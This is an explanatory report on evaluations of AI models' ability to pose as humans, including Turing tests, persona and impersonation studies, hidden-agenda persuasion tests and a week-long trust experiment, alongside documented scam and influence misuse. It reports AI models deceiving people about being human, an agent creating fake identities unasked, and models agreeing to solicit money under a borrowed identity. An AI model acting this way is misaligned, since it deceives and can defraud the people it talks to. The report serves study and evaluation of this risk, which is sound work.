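# Measuring whether AI models can build and sustain deceptive online personas

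## What a deceptive persona is and what it is used for

A deceptive persona is a false identity that someone uses to make another person believe it belongs to a real human being. Confidence tricksters and spies used such identities long before the internet, which mainly made them easier to create. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can now write all the text that a false identity needs, including its side of a long conversation. A *persona evaluation* tests whether a model can create a deceptive persona, maintain it, or use it to change what a *target* does. The target is usually a volunteer, but sometimes a second language model playing the part of one.

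These tests attract interest because AI models could make online deception less dependent on human labor. Running a false identity used to require a person to write each message, so the number of people willing or forced to do this limited the fraud and propaganda that depend on false identities. If a model can write the messages alone, more of both becomes possible. Testing whether it can is harder than it looks, because running a persona involves several quite different jobs.

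### Where the border runs

A persona is deceptive when its target falsely believes a real person is behind it. Many harmless things look much the same on a screen.

A companion app may offer an openly fictional character with a biography as detailed as one a fraudster would invent, and users grow attached to such characters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a Harvard Business Review study that ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI chat. But a user's attachment doesn't indicate deception if the user knows that a model writes the replies.

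An assistant can have a human name without being a deceptive persona. A bank can call its help-desk software Emma, for example, as long as the software truthfully tells customers who ask that it is not a person. This is called *self-disclosure*. If the bank instead instructs the software to insist that Emma is a woman in the Leeds office, Emma becomes a deceptive persona.

Impersonating a specific living person is also deceptive, but it is a different task from sustaining an invented persona. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which people whom the company links to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude read roughly 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were writing to an AI-assisted account. Success in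 impersonation depends on resembling the real person. The activist's contacts knew how he wrote, and some could presumably have telephoned him. The target of an invented persona can only check it against itself and against general knowledge of the world. A model might be good at one task and poor at the other, so a result about one should not be treated as a result about the other.

In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between a deceptive persona and a fictional one. Anthropic also found an app studio in China that filled its dating apps with characters run by Claude while advertising the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and nothing in any single exchange showed the deception. The same messages would have been harmless fiction if the user had known they came from an AI. Evaluators therefore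 cannot tell from a transcript alone whether a persona was deceptive. They have to record what the target believed and, separately, what information the model had about the target's beliefs.

### Four stages, and the terms for judging them

The work divides into four stages: building the identity, making contact, sustaining the identity, and using the trust.

Building the identity means producing a name, biography, occupation, pictures and account history that agree with one another. Testers can assess this without any conversation, by asking judges to rate profiles or by checking the profiles for contradictions. Making contact means getting a stranger to answer. The natural measure is the share of people who reply, but it is awkward to obtain because a realistic test would involve approaching people who have not agreed to take part.

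Sustaining the identity is the stage most people have in mind when they ask whether a machine can pass for human. It can last five minutes or three months. A model needs only a plausible manner for five minutes, but over weeks it also needs to remember its earlier claims, find something to say when nothing has happened, and explain its lapses. Testers commonly measure this stage by the *pass rate*, the share of conversations in which the target judges the model to be human, or by questionnaires about trust.

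A persona uses a target's trust by making a request. The *compliance rate* is the share of targets who do what the persona asks. Because no ethics board would approve stealing from volunteers, testers ask for something harmless and treat agreement as a sign of *exploitable trust*, meaning trust that makes a target willing to carry out a request.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. An account can have an excellent biography without ever talking to anyone individually, and people will chat with someone for a week but still refuse to install an app for them.

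Three terms help distinguish different kinds of result. *Capability* is what a model can do when it is trying and nothing blocks it. For example, a model shows capability if it keeps an invented life story free of contradictions for a week at its operator's request. *Propensity* is how often a model does something when it is free to do otherwise. Evidence for propensity comes from episodes such as a July 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which an agent created fake identities without being asked. *Framing* is all the information available to the model about what the task is, whom it affects and whether it is real. Framing can change whether a model complies without changing its capability. For instance, a request for a false biography can be presented as help with a novel, a research exercise or preparation for a fraud,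 and a model may refuse one version and accept another.

A *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation begins; the dating-app studio used one to assign Claude its characters. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it memory, timing and tools. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, built one that summarised each day's chat so that their agent could continue the conversation the next morning. A *human baseline* is the result that people get when they do the same task under the same conditions. For their seven-day experiment, the same researchers trained human partners to work from the same general plan as the agent. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether a compliance rate of 40 per cent is alarming or is what any friendly stranger would achieve.

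### What scam insiders describe

Besides running the experiment, Gressel and colleagues investigated the trade that such tests simulate. Their investigation is the fullest account available of where language models fit into it.

*Romance-baiting* is a scam in which the scammer builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. It is more commonly called pig butchering, a name the researchers avoid because they consider it dehumanising. Criminal syndicates run the scam from guarded compounds, largely with trafficked labour. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

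Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were higher up (team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists). The researchers reached them through aid organisations, survivor networks and field contacts, and for safety took notes instead of recording. Two researchers independently sorted a shared subset of the interviews by theme and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.82). The sample was purposive, meaning the team sought out people who knew the business, so the interviews are good evidence of how the business works but much weaker evidence of how common any practice is across hundreds of compounds.

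The team describes the scam in three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers message strangers in bulk to find out who has money and who seems receptive. In the Line, they write to the chosen victim daily for weeks or months until the victim trusts them. In the Sinker, senior staff take over and move the victim onto a fraudulent investment platform. These stages correspond fairly closely to making contact, sustaining the identity and using the trust. Building the identity is hardly a separate stage, because the organisation supplies most of it by giving workers scripts, training and bought identity documents for registering accounts.

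In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on Hook and Line. The other 13 per cent handled the Sinker, management, laundering and technical infrastructure. The researchers reconstructed the division from insiders' accounts, including floorplans that trafficking victims had sketched, and from staffing data that its human-resources personnel confirmed. The paper's abstract presents the 87 per cent as a share of scam labour in general, but one division is too little evidence for that, especially as the compounds vary a good deal. The evidence for how the work is divided is broader, because insiders across the whole sample described the same handover to senior specialists at the end. On this account, most of the work is scripted conversation in text, the part of the business that a language model could most obviously take over.

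AI has taken over some of this work. From late 2024 into 2025, the team added questions about AI to its interviews, and all 34 insiders it interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty of them mentioned reaching it through software that disguises a user's location. Operators copied and pasted text to polish the tone of drafts, translate, and draft replies from the victim's earlier messages. Fewer than 35 per cent of the insiders described anything closer to automation, such as model-written opening messages or trials in which one worker ran several model-assisted conversations at once.

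The researchers had reports of automated Hooks, but none of a fully automated Line or of a scam that a model ran from beginning to end. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. That barrier may not last, since the price of model access has been falling. The evidence supports the view that the syndicates have the motive and technical staff to attempt full automation, and that automation of the Hook and the early Line was increasing over the final year of the study. It does not establish the paper's claim that full automation is inevitable. The researchers themselves expect little change in the Sinker, because insiders told them that syndicates entrust it only to their most skilled operators and consider its tasks too critical to automate.

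During the Hook, scammers drop people who have little money, rarely answer or keep voicing doubts, so the targets who remain well into the Line are unusually trusting and well off. Testers give this filtering too little attention. Volunteers in a study haven't gone through it, so the compliance rate in an experiment is not an estimate of the rate in the field, and the error could be large.

AI companies can observe the accounts that scammers open with them, and the companies' reports largely agree with the interviews. The accounts in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) appeared to originate in Cambodia and used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. OpenAI found that scammers mostly used its models for fairly simple tasks like translation, although one operation also had the model write biographies for fake investment experts and continue conversations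 in their voices. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) observed that offenders were adding AI to their existing routines. Neither the interviews nor the company reports would reveal a syndicate that ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines and kept quiet about it.

Scammers also use personas for more than romance. The Cambodia-based group described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) ran investment, romance and gambling schemes and impersonated law enforcement. A model that can convincingly play a romantic interest may not be as convincing as a police officer, so testing it in one role gives little evidence about the other.

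### Personas that a model runs itself

The insider interviews ended in 2025, and more automated cases have since come to light. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators combined manual prompting of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports internal messages suggesting that the network dealt with hundreds of targets at a time, as well as claims of daily revenue in the thousands of dollars. Nobody has verified those claims, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

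The Chinese dating-app studio went much further. During two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people across a network of over 20 apps. Claude ran these personas autonomously and produced about 2.36 million messages. That is an average of fewer than 100 per person, though a few people may have formed long attachments while many left quickly. Users bought credit to keep writing. The studio also paid real people, with about one real profile for every three artificial ones, to do what Claude could not, mainly live video calls.

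So a model has sustained deceptive personas in the field, at scale, without anyone drafting each message. This is consistent with what the insiders said about romance-baiting. Where users pay to keep writing, the conversation itself brings in the money, and the persona never has to persuade someone to transfer their savings after a month of affection. The studio also used humans on video, which shows that it did not trust text alone to allay suspicion. Its software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, giving the operators a crude record of what a pass rate measures. Outsiders have no access to that record, and Anthropic does not say how many users caught on. Anthropic also cautions that the cases in its report are notable ones and not typical misuse.

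Political influence operations use personas differently, because they aim at an audience and often have no particular victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. Claude kept the personas consistent and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore individual posts by real users. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. Nothing went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred sustained, moderate engagement. OpenAI examined planning material from another operation, which also emphasized trustworthy personas with a daily life on Facebook.

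A large network of fake accounts does not guarantee an audience. The later influence cases that Anthropic describes include networks of more than 250, about 300 and about 1,000 fake accounts. Most of the content it found across its influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because Anthropic closed several operations early. Still, a count of personas measures only the first stage of an operation, not whether anyone believed them.

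In employment fraud, the person using a false identity must also be able to do the job. Anthropic (2025) discovered that North Korean operatives had used Claude to obtain and keep remote positions at Fortune 500 technology companies in the United States. The model helped them create elaborate identities with convincing professional backgrounds, complete coding assessments, and deliver the technical work. The target is an employer with a formal procedure for checking applicants, and much of the deception lies in the quality of the code. A test that consists of friendly chat would therefore measure almost none of the abilities this fraud requires.

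Another mismatch between the tests and the uses is that most persona evaluations measure a model on its own. This fits the dating apps, where the model runs the persona, but not the scam compounds or the employment fraud, where a person runs it with a model's help. A model could fail all of these evaluations by giving itself away within an hour and still be a great help to a trafficked worker who needs fluent Portuguese.

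Researchers have approached these uses with four main designs, each of which reaches some of the stages and supports a different kind of claim.

| Design | What takes place | Stages it can reach | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | People chat by text for some minutes and judge whether the other party is human | Sustaining the identity, briefly | The model can pass as human for that long, with judges like these |
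| Conversations over days | People who do not know that a model is involved write to it daily, then receive a harmless request | Sustaining the identity; using the trust | This model with this scaffold can win exploitable trust from people like these, more or less often than the human baseline |
| Simulated targets | A language model plays the target, and software often does the scoring | Any of the four, many times over | One model or setting does better than another against the same simulation; how real people would respond remains open |
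| Open-ended agent tasks | An agent receives a goal and tools, and may or may not invent an identity on the way | Mainly building the identity and making contact | The model sometimes creates a deceptive persona unasked, under these conditions |

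## Testing a persona in short conversations with people

In the quickest persona evaluation with human targets, a volunteer chats by text with an unseen partner for a few minutes, then says whether the partner was a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a version of this test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it measures intelligence. That dispute hardly matters for persona evaluation, because the test directly measures whether a model can convince someone that it is human, which a deceptive persona has to do.

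In the simplest version, the judge has one partner, who may be a person or a model. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test of this kind. With its best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a pass rate of 49.7 per cent, well below the 66 per cent of games in which judges recognised real people as human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, had a pass rate of 22 per cent.

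### A person and a model at once

The same researchers then used the setup Turing proposed, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first results in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the journal PNAS, includes those results and a longer version of the experiment.

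The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, knowing that exactly one of them was human. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that speed alone wouldn't give it away. After at most five minutes, the judge picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges didn't learn whether they were right before the next round. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

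The judge must choose whether the model or the person is the human, so the score includes a human baseline. If judges can't tell them apart, they pick each about half the time.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each under two system prompts. The shorter prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and included the players' instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt and these models after a pilot with five prompts and seven models, so the results with the persona prompt are closer to the models' best performance than to what a casual user would get.

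| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
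| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |

The main result is that GPT-4.5, given the persona prompt, beat the real person in 73 per cent of games, significantly more often than chance in both groups of judges. LLaMa's 56 per cent is less reliable because it averages a clear win among Prolific judges and a score of 45 per cent among students. The students' result counts as a pass because it was not significantly below half, but with only 108 games the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 36 per cent. Judges reliably rejected ELIZA, which was included to check that they were not simply guessing.

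Both models did much worse without the persona prompt, which is a reason not to accept any low score without asking how hard the testers tried to get a better one. Framing also varies between prompts. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes.

GPT-4.5's score above 50 per cent means that it matched the judges' idea of a person better than many actual people did. Judges relied mostly on small talk (61 per cent of games) and on questions about feelings, opinions and humour (50 per cent), and they often gave writing style as their reason. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The human players behaved as themselves, while the model was told to play a slangy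 introvert. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched the model with the same instructions. For fraud, a fairer comparison would be between the model and someone who plays a character for a living.

### Does more time help the judge?

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed fifteen minutes, during which the typical conversation reached 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, a result only just statistically significantly above chance after correction, and LLaMa won 56 per cent.

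*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), a critique of such experiments, points out that the model and the duration changed together, so it is unclear which caused the drop from 73 to 59 per cent. LLaMa allows a better comparison because it played both versions with the persona prompt against judges from Prolific. Its score fell from 65 to 56 per cent, but with around 150 games in each version, chance could easily produce a fall of that size. In the five-minute version, judges did better against LLaMa in the longer games, which suggests that longer conversations help them, but in the fifteen-minute version the number of messages made no difference. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how much a longer conversation helps, though it does show that fifteen minutes is not enough for ordinary judges to identify these models reliably.

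Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests, with older models, in which judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. A pass is specific to the model, prompt and group of judges, and the gap between students and Prolific workers shows how much the judges matter. The students may have done better because they could ask about campus life, which a fellow student would know about.

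The test is harder for a model than real deception because the judges knew that one partner was a machine and spent the whole conversation looking for it, whereas the target of a scam usually has no such warning. It is also easier in one respect, because the judges had nothing to lose by being wrong and Jones and Bergen offered no reward for accuracy. Few judges tried the approaches associated with the best scores, such as typing nonsense or telling the partner to ignore its instructions. Familiarity with language models did not consistently help.

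### Imitating someone the judge knows

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could imitate a specific person to people who know them, which is harder than convincing strangers, who can only compare a persona with people in general. Twelve people agreed to be imitated and shared their message histories, and 114 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances acted as judges. In each three-minute chat, the judge talked either to the person they knew or to a model imitating that person, which replied at roughly that person's typing speed. Some of the set topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, required only the right writing style, while others required facts about the person's life, such as a favourite holiday. The judges knew what the study was about. Unlike Jones and Bergen's judges, they also learned the truth after every chat, so they had a chance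 to improve.

The researchers compared prompting a large commercial model with a sample of the person's messages against fine-tuning a much smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which meant training it further on the person's message history. The prompted models and most of the fine-tuned ones also had a memory, a searchable store of summaries of the person's past conversations.

The prompted models did poorly. GPT-4o passed in 5 per cent of chats, OpenAI's o1 in 13 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25 per cent. They failed mostly because their replies were too polished or too enthusiastic. The small model passed in 44 per cent of chats after training on the full message history, and in 35 per cent after training on 4,000 examples. Shi and colleagues also claim that training on 500 examples is enough to beat the best prompted models, but the model trained that way scored 25.4 per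 cent to Claude's 25.0, which is effectively a tie.

Judges who expected an impostor accepted the real friend or relative as genuine in only 71 per cent of chats, so the model's pass rate of 44 per cent should be compared with 71 per cent rather than 100.

Memory made little difference to how often the fine-tuned model passed. It passed in 42 per cent of chats without memory and 44 per cent with it, a gap well inside the margin of error. With memory, judges' ratings of how human the partner seemed rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale for topics about the person's life, but fell slightly for topics that depended on style. The model sometimes forced a remembered detail into a chat where it didn't belong. A three-minute conversation offers few chances to use memory, so the result is almost no evidence of how useful memory would be to a persona that has to last for weeks.

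Judges did best when they asked about current events or where the partner was just then, because the models had no access to such information. An evaluator should record whether the scaffold supplied live information, since a system that has it may not share this weakness. Asking outright whether the partner was an AI did not work, because the models stayed in character. Even siblings and close friends were easy to fool if they seldom texted the person.

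Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues suspect that a broader public would be worse at detecting the models, and in their data people with more experience of AI did detect them more often. Jones and Bergen found the same pattern in their 2023 test but no consistent effect of AI experience in their three-party tests, so researchers still need to test whether a broader public would do worse.

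The researchers also asked the models to use a borrowed identity to solicit money. Many refused a direct request, but all eventually agreed. This provides some evidence of the models' willingness, but the researchers did not measure how many targets would have paid.

### Judging a profile before anyone talks

IMPersona involved real people, but an invented persona needs a profile that strangers will accept. *DeepPhish* (Mink, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 286 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played a project manager who was receiving LinkedIn connection requests from supposed new colleagues after a company merger. Participants rated how trustworthy each profile seemed and decided whether to accept the request.

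One profile in each set combined real photographs with text based on real résumés. The others had flaws typical of machine generation at the time, such as a distorted face, a photograph of someone too young for the stated career, or a biography that contradicted the job history. Some participants received no warning about generated profiles, and others received training in how to spot them. Participants accepted the profile without these flaws about 90 per cent of the time. Acceptance of flawed profiles ranged from 85 per cent down to 43 per cent in the least favourable condition.

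The 43 per cent may overstate how readily employees would admit strangers to their professional network, because accepting a request in a role-play has no real consequences and the merger gave participants a reason to expect strangers. But the study may also understate the present problem, because it used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the researchers deliberately chose photographs with visible flaws. Current systems make fewer such mistakes, so a good fake might now achieve something closer to the clean profile's 90 per cent, though the study did not test this.

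Training led participants to accept fewer fake profiles, but it also led some to accuse authentic profiles of being fake. Participants found errors in text particularly hard to judge, because a clumsy biography might have been written by a real person who writes badly. A study that reports how many fakes people caught should also report how many real profiles they rejected.

More recent studies have tested only posts. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) found that people are poor at telling machine-written posts from human ones. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) asked Twitter/X users to rate 20 model-generated posts that imitated their style, mixed with two they had written themselves. Nineteen people finished, but the researchers excluded seven who failed to recognise their own posts. Participants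 had been told that an AI wrote everything in the set, which may explain some of those failures and means that the ratings measure resemblance, not deception. Neither study gave participants a photograph, a career and a biography to check against one another, as DeepPhish did.

### Conversations with a hidden goal

All these tests measure only the target's opinion of the persona. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a set of short dialogues to test whether a model can get a person to like it or to do something. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on one of its open models, gives results for that model and three Gemini models. The participants were recruited through Prolific and knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the dialogues did not involve a deceptive persona. They do, however, measure the later steps that such a persona would need.

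In the Charm Offensive test, the participant and the model played two friends catching up after a long time, and 100 participants answered questions about the experience. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on most questions, with 82 per cent of its partners feeling a personal connection and 69 per cent finding it trustworthy, compared with 65 and 66 per cent for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The Hidden Agenda test came closer to a scam. The researchers told participants that the chatbot would help them learn something new, but secretly instructed the model to get them to click a suspicious link, look up a researcher's email address or run obscured computer code. Depending on the model, 18 to 43 per cent of participants clicked the link and 4 to 17 per cent ran the code. The Gemma team thinks the setting raised these rates, since people in a paid study tend to assume it won't hurt them. The report also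 gives no human baseline for this test, so it is hard to say how much of the compliance the model caused.

The other two dialogues produced weak results. Participants with a £20 bonus agreed to give similar amounts to charity whether or not a model had tried to persuade them, with averages between £2.61 and £4.10. On simple factual questions, human persuaders shifted people's beliefs by 23 per cent towards the wrong answer, the most effective model shifted them by 9 per cent, and Gemma 2 had no measurable effect.

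Later studies still use a hidden goal, but this requires safeguards. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the chatbot had an incentive hidden from participants. The researchers treated this as deception that needed ethical approval, kept dangerous subjects out of the conversations, and revealed the incentive afterwards.

By 2026 the weak results on persuasion were out of date. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with several groups of human persuaders over almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers neither told them whether their partner was a person or a model nor asked them to guess. Models shifted attitudes more than every human group. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 percentage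 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had picked the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash.

In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, a model (Claude Opus 4.6) and 18 professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective as the fundraisers. That ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 12 pence, but the model's lead of roughly 15 pence is reliable. The sum was tiny and the cause respectable, so these results can't be used to estimate how often people would send money to a fraudster.

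### Passing, being liked and changing behaviour

The studies contain several cases in which passing as human, being liked and winning compliance don't rise together, even though a con artist needs all three.

ELIZA passed as human with some judges precisely because it was unpleasant. Among Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored lowest for personal connection but got the most people to click the suspicious link, 43 per cent compared with 36 per cent for the much better liked Gemini 1.5 Pro. Personal connection and link-clicking were tested in separate dialogues, so this doesn't prove that charm is useless, but ranking these two models by rapport would have put them in the wrong order on the link task.

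Hackenburg and colleagues tested models that normally answered in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, which no human could do. In one condition, the researchers held the models to about the length and speed of the human debaters. Participants then rated the models 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving them no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers attribute the models' usual advantage in persuasion to the number of factual claims they can fit into a conversation. The accuracy of those claims mattered little, and participants were bad at noticing which ones were false.

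A model that pretends to be human has to write at a human pace, so it gives up the speed that let it beat the experts. The relevant result for a persona is therefore the draw with coached debaters, which is still a high standard. But that result comes from arguments about policy, and someone who trusts a new friend may not be responding to the number of facts in the friend's messages. The donation experiment had no slowed-down condition, so it doesn't show how well a model would raise money while passing for a person.

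None of these measures shows that a persona can last. In eight messages, a model can invent a home town and never be asked about it again. Even the 22 messages of the longer Turing test give a model little time to contradict itself about its invented life, and the target can't think things over for a night or ask a friend for a second opinion. IMPersona gave its models a memory, but that memory contained facts about a real person's life, not details the models had invented.

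The only long interval in these studies was between the conversation and the follow-up. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Participants had talked to the model about a given issue for a quarter of an hour, whereas a romance-baiting persona writes every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

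## Testing a persona over days with people who do not know

A week of daily messages gives a persona time to win someone's trust and to contradict itself. Gressel and colleagues looked for both by having volunteers write to a person and a model for seven days, without telling them that one was a model. As far as the researchers know, nobody had measured before how well a language model deceives people who don't expect to meet one.

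### The seven-day experiment

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and affiliated networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study, of whom 22 finished. These 14 women and 8 men came from 12 countries, and most had a bachelor's or master's degree. They received a modest fee and believed that the study was about how people form relationships online, a true but incomplete description.

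Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with both partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The rules allowed only text, so nobody could ask for a call or a photograph. The partners were of the opposite gender to the volunteer, as scammers' profiles typically are, but kept the conversation platonic. The researchers used scammers' playbooks and victims' chats to plan the week's conversations, which moved from small talk to more personal subjects. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam.

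Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the persona's messages, while GPT-4o summarised the chats and took over during outages. A chatbot connected directly to WhatsApp would have answered instantly in polished paragraphs, never written first, and lost track of the days, so the researchers built a scaffold around the model. It gave the model its persona, the day's plan, summaries of previous days and the latest messages. It also delayed replies, made them look more like casual texting, and kept the persona offline overnight. When a chat went quiet, the scaffold had a model judge whether the volunteer would welcome another message and, if so, sent one. The researchers didn't test a version without these parts, so the results apply to Claude with this scaffold, and how much each part contributed is unknown.

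At the end of the week, before learning the truth, volunteers rated each partner on items adapted from three published trust questionnaires. Overall, they trusted the model more (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would appear in about 7 of 1,000 experiments if people trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). The model also scored higher for reliability and for trust in online conversation, but chance could more easily explain those gaps (p = 0.076 and 0.085). So volunteers felt that the model listened to them, but it is less clear that they would have relied on it to keep a promise, and a fake investment scheme needs both kinds of trust.

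Of the 22 volunteers, 10 complied with the model (46 per cent) and 4 with the human partners (18 per cent). That is too few people to tell how large the true difference is. Volunteers sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the model.

The model made some glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time, but volunteers readily accepted its apology for being forgetful. People who think they are talking to a human tend to interpret mistakes as human ones. Jones and Bergen's judges, who were trying to spot a machine, had less reason to be lenient.

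### How fair the comparison was

The two partners differed in more than being human or artificial.

| | Model partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the messages | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in reserve | People from the university, as part of their regular work |
| Preparation | A detailed persona and instructions for each day | Six hours of training over two days, a similar persona, and lessons from the pilot |
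| Availability | Usually replied within minutes and restarted quiet chats | Whatever one person could manage |
| App | A productivity app | A puzzle app |
| Pretext | The persona had helped to improve the app, which it first mentioned on day five | A different one |

In the study by Gressel and colleagues, a model beat university employees who had six hours of training over two days. The researchers say that real scammers have months of practice and work under coercion, so the employees' performance is probably a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can do. That is fair, but it also limits the main finding, because experts might shrink the gap, as elite debaters did in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. People who already chat with strangers for a living would be a stronger human baseline, especially if they earned a bonus for each installed app. The researchers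 describe the training but not how many employees took part. If there were only a few, one dull conversationalist could have lowered the human score for many volunteers.

Another problem is that volunteers wrote at least twice as much to the model as to the person, so they may have trusted it more because it was better company or because they talked to it more. The distinction may not matter for estimating the threat, since a fraudster using the model could also give victims constant attention. But showing that the model wins more trust per message requires ruling out the difference in volume. An evaluator could cap the number of messages or give the human partners enough colleagues to cover the same hours.

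The use of different apps is a more serious flaw because it affects the most quoted result. A volunteer might want a habit tracker but not a puzzle app. The model also had two days to prepare its request and could present it as a favour to someone who had worked on the app, and a favour is harder to refuse than a recommendation. Randomly assigning the apps and pretexts to the partners would have removed this problem with almost no extra work. Both requests also came on the same day, so a volunteer who had just installed one app may have been less willing to install another.

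Both partners introduced themselves in their first messages as part of the study team, which probably raised compliance because volunteers associated their requests with the university. The Gemma team suspected a similar effect in its own tests. The model's request also included a shortened web link, although the study's safeguards supposedly excluded links. Some volunteers may have complied because they thought the request was part of the study, while others may have refused because it broke the rules. Neither response is strong evidence of how they would treat a friend they had met online.

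Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end. The researchers attribute this to non-study reasons, but elsewhere they mention "time commitment or interest", and if someone lost interest in a persona, the persona failed to keep its target. Each volunteer had both a model and a human partner, so the withdrawals can't have left either with an easier group, but they do affect the compliance rates. If all ten would have refused both requests, compliance among the 32 would have been about 31 per cent for the model and 13 per cent for the human partners.

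The volunteers who stayed also had to write every day to qualify for their fee, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a persona can hold a stranger's attention in the first few days, when real scammers lose many of their targets. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Both models are now more than a year old. Newer ones may write more convincingly, but their developers may also have trained them to refuse such a role more often. The 46 per cent figure therefore describes one older system, and the experiment is worth repeating with newer models.

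### Did the volunteers already suspect?

After the trust questionnaires, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, whereas guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one saw it coming. They think the volunteers overlooked or excused oddities during the week and reinterpreted them once they knew an AI was involved.

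Hindsight bias can explain why people would claim to have known all along, but not why 20 of them picked the right partner before the researchers told them which one was the AI. They must have remembered something that distinguished the model from the person. The disclosure may have helped, since it described the AI as "designed to build trust" and so pointed to the warmer partner. A volunteer could have chosen correctly from that clue without having noticed anything mechanical in the chats.

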